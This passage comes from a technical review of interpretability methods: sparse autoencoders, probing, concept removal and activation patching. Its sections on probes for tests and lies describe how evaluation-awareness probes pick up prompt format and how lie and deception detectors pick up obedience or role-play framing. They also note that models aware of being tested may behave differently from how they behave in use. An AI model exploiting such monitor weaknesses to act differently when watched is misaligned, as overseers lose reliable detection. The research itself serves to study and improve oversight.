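$$(w_1 - w_2) \cdot (w_1 + w_2) = 0$$

and the second latent rebuilds the whole activation by itself. The reconstruction is just as good, but the penalty has dropped from 2 to 1. (It drops to about 1.4 if every direction must have length 1.) The training objective therefore rewards a "starts with S" latent that is zero on a word that starts with S.

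Chanin and colleagues found a very similar case in Gemma-2-2B. A latent that tracked words beginning with S fairly well was inactive on "short", where a latent for that particular word had taken over its role. An analyst who saw the zero would conclude that the feature was absent, when it was an unlabeled part of a latent that the analyst had already named for something else. The derivation doesn't depend on superposition either, since the two directions are perpendicular.

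Leask and colleagues (2025) asked more generally whether latents are canonical units, meaning unique, complete and impossible to break down further, and their results suggest they are not. They took latents from a larger dictionary that had no close match in a smaller one, added them to the smaller one, and cut its error by about 10%. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 latents, and it explained 55% of the variance in those directions using about four smaller pieces for each. But Shi and colleagues point out that this second test breaks up the directions mathematically and doesn't show that the network itself uses the pieces.

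Results also depend on the random seed used to start training. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier comparison by Paulo and Belrose in which two dictionaries for Llama-3-8B, trained on identical data, shared only 30% of their latents. In GPT-2 and several other models, Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents were less likely to recur than randomly chosen ones. They ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

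The cause was again the dominant direction, *v*. If the dictionary has to rebuild 10*v*, it can use one latent along *v* or two latents along $(v + u)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(v - u)/\sqrt{2}$, where *u* is any perpendicular direction of length 1. The two latents work because their *u* parts cancel. TopK training doesn't favor either solution, and there are endless choices of *u*, so each seed ends up with a different set of latents. Removing one of the two latents leaves 5*v* plus either 5*u* or −5*u*, a component that was never in the activation. Delisle and Tan found that such failed cancellations caused most of the damage, so these latents ranked highly because of how the dictionary's latents combined to rebuild the activation.

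Penalizing the size of latent values largely solves this problem, since the penalty is about 14.1 for the pair and 10 for the single latent. Removing the dominant direction before training also works. In the affected models, it raised the share of top latents that recurred to between 73% and 99.5%. But across whole dictionaries the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so removing the direction fixed the ranking without making the dictionary unique.

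More data helps only up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave reconstructions almost as good as training on 500 million, but only 2% of the latents strictly matched those in the 500-million-token dictionary. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. The paper also proves that the latents would eventually converge under four assumptions, one of which is that all the best-scoring dictionaries contain the same latents. If several different dictionaries are equally good, extra data gives no basis for choosing between them.

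Groups of latents may be more dependable than individual ones. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that latents that did not recur across seeds often lay in subspaces that did. A conclusion about such a subspace could hold across seeds even if a conclusion about one of its latents did not.

Circuits have the same problem, since verb agreement has at least two compact explanations, one in latents and one in neurons. Marks and colleagues had needed far more neurons than latents to explain it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, revisited those tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured neurons inside the MLP layers instead of the layers' outputs, and used a better method to select them. About 200 neurons then gave almost perfect results, so neurons matched MLP latents for sparsity, with no remainder.

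Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied small networks that compute true-or-false functions, where they could list every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the same causal tests. Because the search was exhaustive, missing data or an incomplete search can't account for the multiple explanations.

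### What it would take to identify the features

Causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, studies when hidden causes can be recovered from what they produce. In its usual framework, as Joshi and colleagues describe it, hidden variables *c* generate observations $x = g(c)$ through an unknown process *g*, and the aim is to recover *c* from *x*. Reordering or rescaling the variables makes no real difference, so the best possible outcome is to recover them up to order and scale. Alternatives that fit the evidence equally well form an equivalence class.

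Without further assumptions, that class is enormous. Take the linear case $h = Wf$, where *f* lists the feature values and the columns of *W* are their directions. For any invertible matrix *R*,

$$h = Wf = (WR^{-1})(Rf)$$

so the features *Rf*, with directions $WR^{-1}$, produce exactly the same activations. Assuming that the features are statistically independent rules out many choices of *R*, but not always all of them. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are independent and both follow the standard bell curve, then so are and do

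$$g_1 = (f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}, \quad g_2 = (f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$$

No amount of data could identify the real pair. The problem is worse if *g* can be nonlinear. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that unsupervised recovery is then impossible without additional structure.

The choice matters for causal claims because it changes what "everything else being equal" means. Raising $f_1$ with $f_2$ held fixed moves the activation along $w_1$, whereas raising $g_1$ with $g_2$ held fixed moves it along $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$. These two interventions can have different effects on the output.

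Sparsity is one kind of additional structure. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are usually zero and seldom active together, then $g_1$ and $g_2$ are a less sparse description, because both become active whenever either original feature does. In the toy network, a text that mentions only Christmas has the activation (0.6, 0.8). A dictionary with a Christmas latent can represent this activation using that latent alone, with value 1, while the dictionary without one needs two latents whose values add up to 1.4.

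How far sparsity helps depends on overlap. Suppose the directions are known and the largest overlap between any two is *μ*, the dictionary's coherence. A classical theorem guarantees that a description using *k* latents is the sparsest one possible, and unique, if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$$

In the toy network, *μ* is 0.8, the overlap between features 2 and 3, so the guarantee covers only one active feature at a time. A holiday letter shows what can go wrong with two. Its activation, (1.6, 0.8), is December plus Christmas, but it is also 1.6 units of December plus 0.8 of feature 2. Both descriptions use two latents. (Adding up the values, as the SAE's penalty does, happens to favour the right one here, by 2 to 2.4.)

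Low coherence lets more features be active at once without ambiguity. But if a network has more features than dimensions, their directions must overlap, and according to Shi and colleagues, coherence-based guarantees then hold only up to a number of active features that is about the square root of the number of dimensions. For Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, that is on the order of 64 active features. Stronger conditions on the directions can guarantee more, but someone would have to check that the network meets them. Miller and colleagues think the latents in existing SAEs overlap too much for a canonical dictionary to be possible.

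In practice the directions aren't known either. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this harder problem on artificial data with 3,200 known sparse features in 100 dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that two popular SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions. TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, recovery ranged from 7% to 43% across designs. An analyst of a real language model has no list of true features to check results against.

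A sparsity penalty can even hide features that always occur together. If a sample contains only recipes and holiday letters, a single latent along (1.6, 0.8) rebuilds every activation with a penalty of about 1.8, while separate latents for December and Christmas would have a penalty of 2. The dictionary with the lowest penalty therefore has one latent for "holiday letter", from which the two features can't be told apart.

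Varied interventions can supply the missing information. If two texts differ only in whether they mention December, subtracting one activation from the other gives $d_1$. A pair that differs only in whether they mention Christmas gives $d_3$. Sparse shift autoencoders, a 2025 method that Joshi and colleagues use as an example, extend this idea to pairs of texts in which an unknown number of concepts change. They decompose the differences between activations into sparse features, rather than decomposing single activations. If the changes are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that changed, up to order and scale.

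The changes don't have to be labeled in advance, so the method is attractive for finding unlabeled features. But the features must change separately, a limit Joshi and colleagues illustrated with sentiment and topic. In the toy network, if every pair turned a recipe into a letter, the method would yield only the combined difference (1.6, 0.8), no matter how many pairs there were. Analysts can write new texts to separate two concepts they already suspect, but they can't deliberately do this for a concept they haven't thought of.

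An analyst with full access to the network can create another kind of variation by setting activations to values that no text produces. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Liu for functions that add up separate responses, each depending on the input along only one direction. Under certain conditions, someone who can choose the inputs and observe the outputs can recover all the directions, even if there are more directions than dimensions. In the toy network, the output changes only when *h* moves along $d_3$, so a few trials would reveal that direction but nothing about $d_1$ as a separate feature, because the output has no separate response to December. The many layers that follow an activation in a language model also may not have the simple form that Liu's result assumes.

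### When an incomplete dictionary is good enough

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts a researcher couldn't have specified beforehand, such as what makes readers click on a headline or what a language model represents while adding numbers. A dictionary used this way is a source of suggestions, so it doesn't have to contain every feature or be the only possible dictionary.

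This is a good argument when other evidence tests the suggestion. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. They looked through the latents the classifier relied on and removed those that seemed to be about gender, after which the classifier generalised better. That improvement would count even if another seed had produced different latents. Without such a test, a convincing label is weak evidence. Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of some SAEs at or near their random starting values. Descriptions of these SAEs' latents still scored 0.87 for predicting the latents' activity, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

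The argument is much weaker for claims that something is absent. If no latent in a dictionary seems to represent deception, a deception feature may still be in the remainder, or other latents may have absorbed it. An incomplete dictionary also cannot show that a list of causes is exhaustive or that an edit changed only one feature, because those claims also cover whatever the dictionary missed.

Researchers may not need a dictionary to detect a property they can already name. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations. Peng and colleagues explain that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and the missing part may be what the classifier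 needs.

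## Probing: what can be read from activations

Probes read activations directly and are the simplest way to look for a property that already has a name. They avoid some problems of dictionaries, such as feature absorption and latents that change with the random seed. But a probe learns whatever separates its two groups of training examples, which can be an unlabeled feature instead of the intended property.

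### What a probe's accuracy measures

To build a probe for "mentions December", a researcher labels texts by whether they mention December, runs the network on each text, and records the activation *h* at one layer. A linear probe computes the score $w \cdot h + b$. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the score is positive for texts that mention December and negative for the others, while the network stays fixed. The researcher then reports how often the probe is right on new texts.

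A probe's accuracy depends on the network, its training data, the type of probe and the probing dataset (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). If 86% of the examples belong to one class, a probe with 87% accuracy does barely better than one that always picks that class. Probes can even extract a good deal of information from networks with random weights. So accuracy estimates only how well this kind of classifier can predict the label from this activation, on texts like those in the sample.

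A probe can be just as accurate when the network stores only a correlated feature. Suppose a version of the toy network stores Christmas but not December. Half the texts mention December, and in a share κ of all texts, December and Christmas are either both present or both absent. A probe for December can only read Christmas, so its accuracy is κ. On holiday letters and recipes, κ is 1, so the probe is always right even though the network doesn't store December.

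Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, demonstrated this in trained networks. In one task, the network decided whether a sentence contradicts the one before it. Contradictions often contain negation words such as "nobody", so the researchers trained the network only on examples without such words, which gave it no reason to represent negation. They then trained probes for negation on datasets with different values of κ, here the share of examples in which negation and contradiction go together. At κ = 0.5, where the two are uncorrelated, the probe was about 50% accurate, so the network apparently had no negation feature. The probe's accuracy rose with κ. They got the same result with artificial sentences, where the task was to spot number words and the absent concept was sentence length.

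One might expect a probe to ignore correlated features when the right one is available. Kumar and colleagues prove that it may not, even if the right feature alone gives perfect accuracy. Let *p* be the feature the researcher wants and *m* a correlated one, and take four training activations (*p*, *m*):

$$(1, 1), \quad (-1, -1), \quad (3, -1), \quad (-3, 1)$$

The correct label is the sign of *p*. A probe that reads only *p* classifies all four activations correctly, and the nearest ones lie at distance 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights *p* and *m* equally also classifies all four correctly, and each lies √2 (about 1.41) from its boundary. Common training methods favor the wider margin, so they produce the second probe, which will misclassify a new activation such as (0.5, −1).

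To measure this reliance, Kumar and colleagues define a spuriousness score. It uses the minority group, meaning the examples that break the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words. The score compares the probe's accuracy on this group with that of a clean probe, trained on examples that all have the same task label so that the task can't help:

$$\psi = \left| 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the probe on the minority group}}{\text{accuracy of a clean probe on the minority group}} \right|$$

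If the clean probe classifies 90% of the minority group correctly and the ordinary probe 45%, the score is 0.5. But researchers need labels for the correlated property to identify the minority group, so they can't use the score to detect a probe's reliance on an unlabeled feature.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied correlated features without naming them. They worked with ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses. For each kind, they trained a standard probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 images without the object that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without the object. The second probe for "horse" was therefore trained without any images labeled as containing a horse.

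On a balanced test set, where guessing gives 50%, the standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the deliberately misaligned ones 74%. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical and 0 perpendicular), compared with 0.44 between the standard probes for "sink" and "toilet". Some of this similarity is expected, because the false positives were images that the standard probe scored highly. The 74% is harder to dismiss, since it measures how well the misaligned probes detect the real object. Visualizations suggested that the standard probe for "car" responded partly to roads and vegetation.

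### Probes for tests and lies

The same problem affects probes for properties that matter to AI safety, such as evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. This ability could make a model's behavior in tests a poor guide to its behavior in use. Researchers usually look for it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. But benchmark questions also tend to have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, so the probe may be detecting the format instead.

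*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's purpose (evaluation or real use) from its format. The study took prompts from benchmarks and from real chatbot users, and used a language model to rewrite some of the user prompts as benchmark-style questions. It used the first lines of dialogues from a conversational test as free-form evaluation prompts. The study trained one probe of Llama-3.1-8B in the standard way, on benchmark questions and free-form user prompts of similar length. It trained a second on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label.

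| Prompts | Format | Standard probe: classified as evaluation | Probe trained on all four groups: classified as evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the benchmark format. Rewriting user prompts in a formal academic tone, without that format, had almost no effect on the probe's output.

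The second probe looks much better, but all the user prompts, including the rewritten ones, came from a single collection of chats, so it may have learned another correlate, membership in that collection. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, although researchers use those prompts only for testing. The second probe therefore doesn't detect a general sense of being tested.

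A probe's results can depend on the exact wording of the prompts used to build it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions for evaluation awareness by subtracting average activations on prompts that suggest normal use from those on prompts that announce a test. The tasks stayed the same while the framing varied across 36 combinations. With some combinations, evaluation awareness appeared to grow with model size across four sizes of Qwen2.5, and with others it appeared to shrink. The correlation with size was +0.94 for one combination and −0.82 for another that used the same test announcement. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. These models were small (up to 7 billion parameters), but the result is a strong reason not to compare models using a single pair of wordings.

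Lie detectors have been tested more thoroughly. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, to test whether probes from earlier work would still classify the characters' answers as false. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one (guessing gives 0.5).

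At first, most of the probes did well on Llama 3.3 70B, scoring about 0.86 to 0.94. But the true answers came from the normal assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the instructions. The researchers then placed both answers after the same instructions to play the character. One probe reads the model's activations after the model is asked "Did you lie?" Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it usually rated the lie as more truthful than the true answer.

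One explanation is that the probes had learned to detect obedience, because honest answers usually follow instructions. To test this, the researchers asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this instruction, while the false one, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, and the other one did badly on several other tests.

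The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to give wrong answers, so that truth and obedience no longer went together. It scored 0.98 when both answers followed the same character instructions, and 1.00 on the obedience test and on two similar tests, for how likely an answer is and whether it matches a character's beliefs. The perfect scores are weaker evidence because the training data targeted these correlates, but the 0.98 does suggest that breaking the correlations helped. There are probably other correlates that the tests don't cover. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three tests of known correlates, but some unidentified factor distorted its scores, and it got only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character instructions.

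Lin and Liu found a related failure in earlier deception probes, which often gave false positives when a model was being openly sarcastic, rehearsing a scene or translating someone else's deceptive line.

### Control tasks and balanced data

Researchers have developed several remedies for different problems. The best known is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers assign each word a random label and train the probe to predict these labels instead of the real ones. The probe can succeed only by memorizing them, so its accuracy shows how much it can learn by itself. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Belinkov reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more complex ones low selectivity.

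Control tasks don't address correlated features. The December probe that actually detects Christmas would do perfectly on letters and recipes and badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high.

Balanced data addresses confounders, as the new lie detector shows, but only those someone has thought of. Adding a sentence about December to a randomly chosen half of the texts also balances any unlabeled features the texts already contained. However, the added sentence can bring unlabeled features of its own, such as winter weather or a particular date format.

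Noël's experiment suggests that these leftover differences can be large. Because the tasks were identical, only the framing could separate the two groups. Directions built from the same wordings and different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but changing the wordings reduced it to 0.37. This is a concern for designs that rely on matched prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and infers that the probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Matching rules out many correlates, but this inference is too quick because the wording within each pair still has to differ somehow. Using many wordings helps. In Noël's data, a measure of how reliably scores distinguish models, on a scale from 0 to 1, would rise to at most 0.02 with unlimited tasks but to 0.54 with unlimited wordings.

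### Modeling how the data arose

A more ambitious remedy is to write down a causal model of the process that produced the texts and test whether the network has learned that model's hidden variables. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) did this for a language model trained on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The training data showed the grid before and after each program, but not the steps between. Jin and Rinard trained probes to read the robot's intermediate states, such as its position and direction.

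A probe could succeed by computing the robot's position itself from a list of commands encoded in the activations. To test for this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands different meanings, so that "turn right", for example, turned the robot left. They computed the robot's states under the new meanings and trained a probe to predict them from the same activations. The commands are equally informative about both sets of states, but the language model's training data reflected only the original meanings. If the probe for the original states is more accurate, the difference must reflect something the model learned.

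Subtracting one probe's accuracy in the second world greatly lowered both of its results and corrected their ranking. For states after the same number of steps as in the training programs, the result fell from about 51% to about 15 percentage points. For states after other numbers of steps, it fell from about 58% to about 7 points.

This method can cancel the contribution of an unlabeled feature if the feature is equally useful in both worlds. But it requires a second world that is at least as easy to probe, and someone has to know what would have happened in it. That is possible for a robot on a grid but usually not for ordinary language. Jin and Rinard illustrate the difficulty by asking what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

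### Removing a property

None of these remedies shows whether the network uses the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried to test this by removing the property and checking whether the network got worse at its task. They trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it used from every activation, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common class.

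They applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Removing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut its accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas removing the same number of random directions cut it to 89.7%. A probe could also tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing. Yet removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy when it could see the word it was predicting, and lowered it by only about one percentage point when the word was hidden, as in its training. So a property can be easy to decode but hardly affect the output.

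The drop for parts of speech is harder to interpret, because removing a feature also alters features correlated with it. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every class, or equivalently, when no entry of the activation covaries with the label. Suppose that Christmas is correlated with December, and that a linear readout of Christmas still works perfectly after someone removes December. The readout would be higher on average for texts that mention December, so it would help predict December, and the removal would be incomplete. Complete removal must therefore alter every linearly readable feature that is correlated with the target.

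This happens even without overlap. Let December lie along (1, 0) and Christmas along (0, 1), with each in half the texts and the two agreeing in 90% of them. The average activations with and without December differ by (1, 0.8). The *LEACE* method makes the smallest edit, on average, that equalises them. In this case it is

$$h' = h - (1, 0.8)(z_1 - 0.5)$$

A letter that mentions both December and Christmas goes from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.6), and a recipe that mentions neither goes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.4). Removing December shrinks the difference between their Christmas values from 1 to 0.2. If the network's output is $\text{ReLU}(z_3 - 0.6)$, which depends only on Christmas, the average output falls from 0.20 to 0.04. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the network relies heavily on December.

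Kumar and colleagues applied the removal method from *Amnesic Probing* to classifiers of real text that they had trained not to use a concept. Removing the concept should have had no effect, but when the concept and task were correlated, removal reduced the contradiction classifier to random guessing.

Elazar and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. As a second check, they gave BERT the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its final step to use them. If performance recovered, they took this as evidence that losing the property could explain the drop, though they acknowledged that the removal might also have deleted other properties. In the December example, the labels would partly make up for the loss of Christmas, because they predict it 90% of the time. Deleting random directions isn't an adequate check either, since random directions are unlikely to match the correlated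 features.

Removing one feature can also distort activations if its direction overlaps with another's. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two features whose directions have length 1 and overlap by ρ. Deleting the second direction leaves the first with only $1 - \rho^2$ of its squared length. An oblique projection can remove the second while preserving the first exactly, but it must stretch some activations by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. For the December and Christmas directions of the original toy network, where ρ is 0.6, this minimum is 1.25.

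Newer methods can protect chosen information when removing a concept. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces SPLINCE, which prevents linear probes from detecting the concept. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), SPLINCE also preserves the activation's covariance with a task label. It needs that label, so researchers can't use it to target a feature nobody has identified for protection.

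Removal experiments are more informative when performance doesn't drop, because a drop may mean that the network was using the property or anything correlated with it. Without a drop, the network probably didn't need any of the deleted information, although it might still use a nonlinear trace of the property or a backup copy elsewhere.

### Where probes remain useful

A probe can show that a property is decodable from an activation on a specified set of prompts, regardless of which features carry the information. This is often enough for monitoring. For example, a December detector that actually relies on a Christmas feature will work as long as the two occur together. But a monitor for lies has to work in unfamiliar situations, where such correlations are most likely to break.

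Good tests therefore use cases where a probe can't rely on obvious correlates. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reports success in detecting sabotage and unspoken deception, includes one such test. The researchers kept questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint pushing it towards a different answer. They compared honest and deceptive replies to the same question, so a probe couldn't use the question or the hint to distinguish them. But the deceptive reply was also the one that followed the hint, so the probe could still be detecting obedience rather than deception. This is worth checking, given how the earlier lie detectors failed.

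A probe may also decode a property that the network doesn't use. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes could learn to predict a property even though it had the same value throughout the network's training data, and so was useless for its task. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise found that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it.

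Coconut trains a language model to reason in activations, called thoughts, instead of words. Earlier researchers had decoded from these thoughts what looked like a systematic search through possible routes. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a control model that didn't feed its thoughts back into itself, even though this feedback was supposed to produce the search. Deleting all of Coconut's thoughts barely changed its accuracy on the route-finding task, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but cut its accuracy on arithmetic problems from 35.7% to 7.7%.

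## Patching whole components

A probe can decode a property that the network never uses. To find out what the network does use, researchers often patch a whole component, such as an attention head, by replacing its output with the output it produces on a different input. This doesn't require naming any features, so the result doesn't depend on a dictionary or a probe. But in 2026 a comparison with medical statistics showed that the standard version of the experiment adds two different effects together.

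### Patching as mediation analysis

Mediation analysis estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. Vig and colleagues, who applied it to language models, use an example from Pearl in which a drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin. In a network, the input corresponds to the drug and the component to the aspirin. All other routes from input to output make up the component's bypass.

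A patching experiment needs a clean input, which produces the behavior under study, and a corrupted input, which does not. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) pair "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome", with "The Louvre is in", which it should continue with "Paris". If the behavior under study is answering "Rome", the Colosseum prompt is the clean input. Noising means running the model on the clean input but replacing the component's output with its output from the corrupted run. This tests whether the model needs the component's clean output to maintain the behavior. Denoising means running the model on the corrupted input with the component's clean output, which tests whether that output is enough to restore the behavior.

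Let *a* be the clean input and *a′* the corrupted one. *M(a)* is the component's output on the clean input, and *Y* measures the model's answer, for example by how strongly it prefers "Rome" to "Paris". $Y(a, M(a'))$ is then the answer on the clean input with the component's corrupted output patched in. Noising measures the natural indirect effect:

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect:

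$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

These names follow *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026). Usage varies. For example, Vig and colleagues use "indirect effect" for a quantity that has the form of the PIE.

The researcher chooses which input counts as clean, and swapping the labels turns the noising effect into the negative of the denoising effect, and vice versa. So noising and denoising differ in which input the rest of the network is processing when the component is replaced.

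### Confounding between mediator and outcome

Medical researchers can rarely run either experiment. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* (Lee, Herbert and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of hand exercises for 490 people with rheumatoid arthritis. After a year, hand function had improved 4.4 points more on a 100-point scale with exercise than with usual care. A later analysis attributed 1.1 of those points to stronger grip.

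The trial randomized exercise but couldn't randomize grip strength. If patients in better general health gained more strength and also recovered more function for other reasons, general health would confound the relation between mediator and outcome, and the estimate of 1.1 would be wrong. Lee and colleagues report that a moderate amount of leftover confounding, 0.30 on a scale up to 1, would reduce the estimate to zero.

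Patching removes this problem because the researcher sets the component's output and compares two runs on the same input. The researcher can also observe $Y(a, M(a'))$ directly. In the trial, this would require a patient who exercises but has the grip strength they would have had without exercising, and no such patient exists.

Confounding would otherwise be an especially serious problem in networks. *Causal mediation analysis* (Fernainy, Godard-Sebillotte and colleagues, 2025) lists a further assumption of the medical method, that the treatment doesn't affect any confounder of the mediator and the outcome. This assumption almost always fails for a component inside a network. The residual stream entering a head's layer depends on the input and feeds both the head and the path that bypasses it.

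Such a variable is called a recanting witness. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) defines it as a variable that the treatment affects along a path the analyst wants to count, and that affects the outcome along both another such path and a path the analyst wants to exclude. Isolating the head's contribution would require the stream to have its clean value where it feeds the head and its corrupted value where it feeds the bypass. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showed in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005) that when a causal diagram has no hidden variables, the effect along a chosen set of paths is identifiable exactly when there is no recanting witness.

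Denoising avoids this by supplying both values, the head's output from the clean run and everything in the bypass from the corrupted run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the result is exactly the effect along the paths through the component. But probably no single input would produce this mixture of the two runs.

### The extra term in noising

Noising doesn't isolate those paths. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

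$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

where INT is the interaction between the component and its bypass:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

The toy network shows where this term comes from. Suppose one component writes December into *h* and another writes Christmas. The clean input is a holiday letter, with output 1.0, and the corrupted input is a recipe, with output 0. Patching the December component's clean output into the recipe run leaves the output at 0, so its PIE is 0. Patching its recipe output into the letter run lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.4, so its NIE is 0.6. The interaction is

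$$1.0 - 0 - 0.4 + 0 = 0.6$$

so the whole noising effect is interaction. The December component affects the output only when the Christmas component is active, which is the hidden effect modifier from before, now acting between components.

The total difference between the two inputs also includes the pure direct effect (PDE), which is what the bypass does by itself:

$$Y(a) - Y(a') = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

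For the December component, this is 1.0 = 0 + 0.4 + 0.6. Both separate effects can even be zero. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of a drug that activates certain proteins and then works with them to attack a disease. Neither has any effect on the disease without the other, so the entire effect is interaction.

Heimersheim and Nanda had already used logic gates to warn that noising and denoising can give different results. If the output needs both A and B, denoising A alone doesn't restore the behavior, because B is still corrupted, but noising A breaks it. A therefore has a PIE of 0, an NIE of 1 and an INT of 1. If either A or B is enough, denoising A restores the behavior and noising A leaves it intact, so the PIE is 1, the NIE is 0 and the INT is −1. A researcher who used only one of the two methods would miss A in one of these circuits.

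### When the interaction is large

The size of the interaction depends on how curved the rest of the network's response is. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and $\delta_B$ the corresponding difference in the bypass. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream, just after the component has written to it, into the answer *Y*. If Ψ is smooth, as it is in GPT-2 and most current language models, then

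$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi \rVert$$

Here $\nabla^2 \Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature, and $\bar{H}$ is its average over the parallelogram whose corners are the streams in the four runs. The maximum is over the same parallelogram. The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass doesn't change between the two inputs, or if their effects on the answer simply add up. It can grow when the two inputs produce very different activations.

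Ψ includes the choice of *Y*, so interaction, like effect modification in general, depends on the scale of measurement. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a word's logit (its raw score) can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

### The indirect object circuit

The best-known test case is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) measured the model's performance by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

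Wang and colleagues traced the behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three groups (duplicate token, induction and previous token heads) together detect that "John" appears twice, and where. S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Two negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used a set of sentences, called pABC, with the same grammar but three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

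If interactions were small, noising and denoising would rank a model's components in nearly the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found nearly identical rankings for subject–verb agreement, where the rank correlation between NIE and PIE is 0.996. The rankings agree much less for indirect object identification with pABC sentences, where the correlation is 0.509, and hardly at all for the same task in the larger GPT-2 medium, where it is 0.15.

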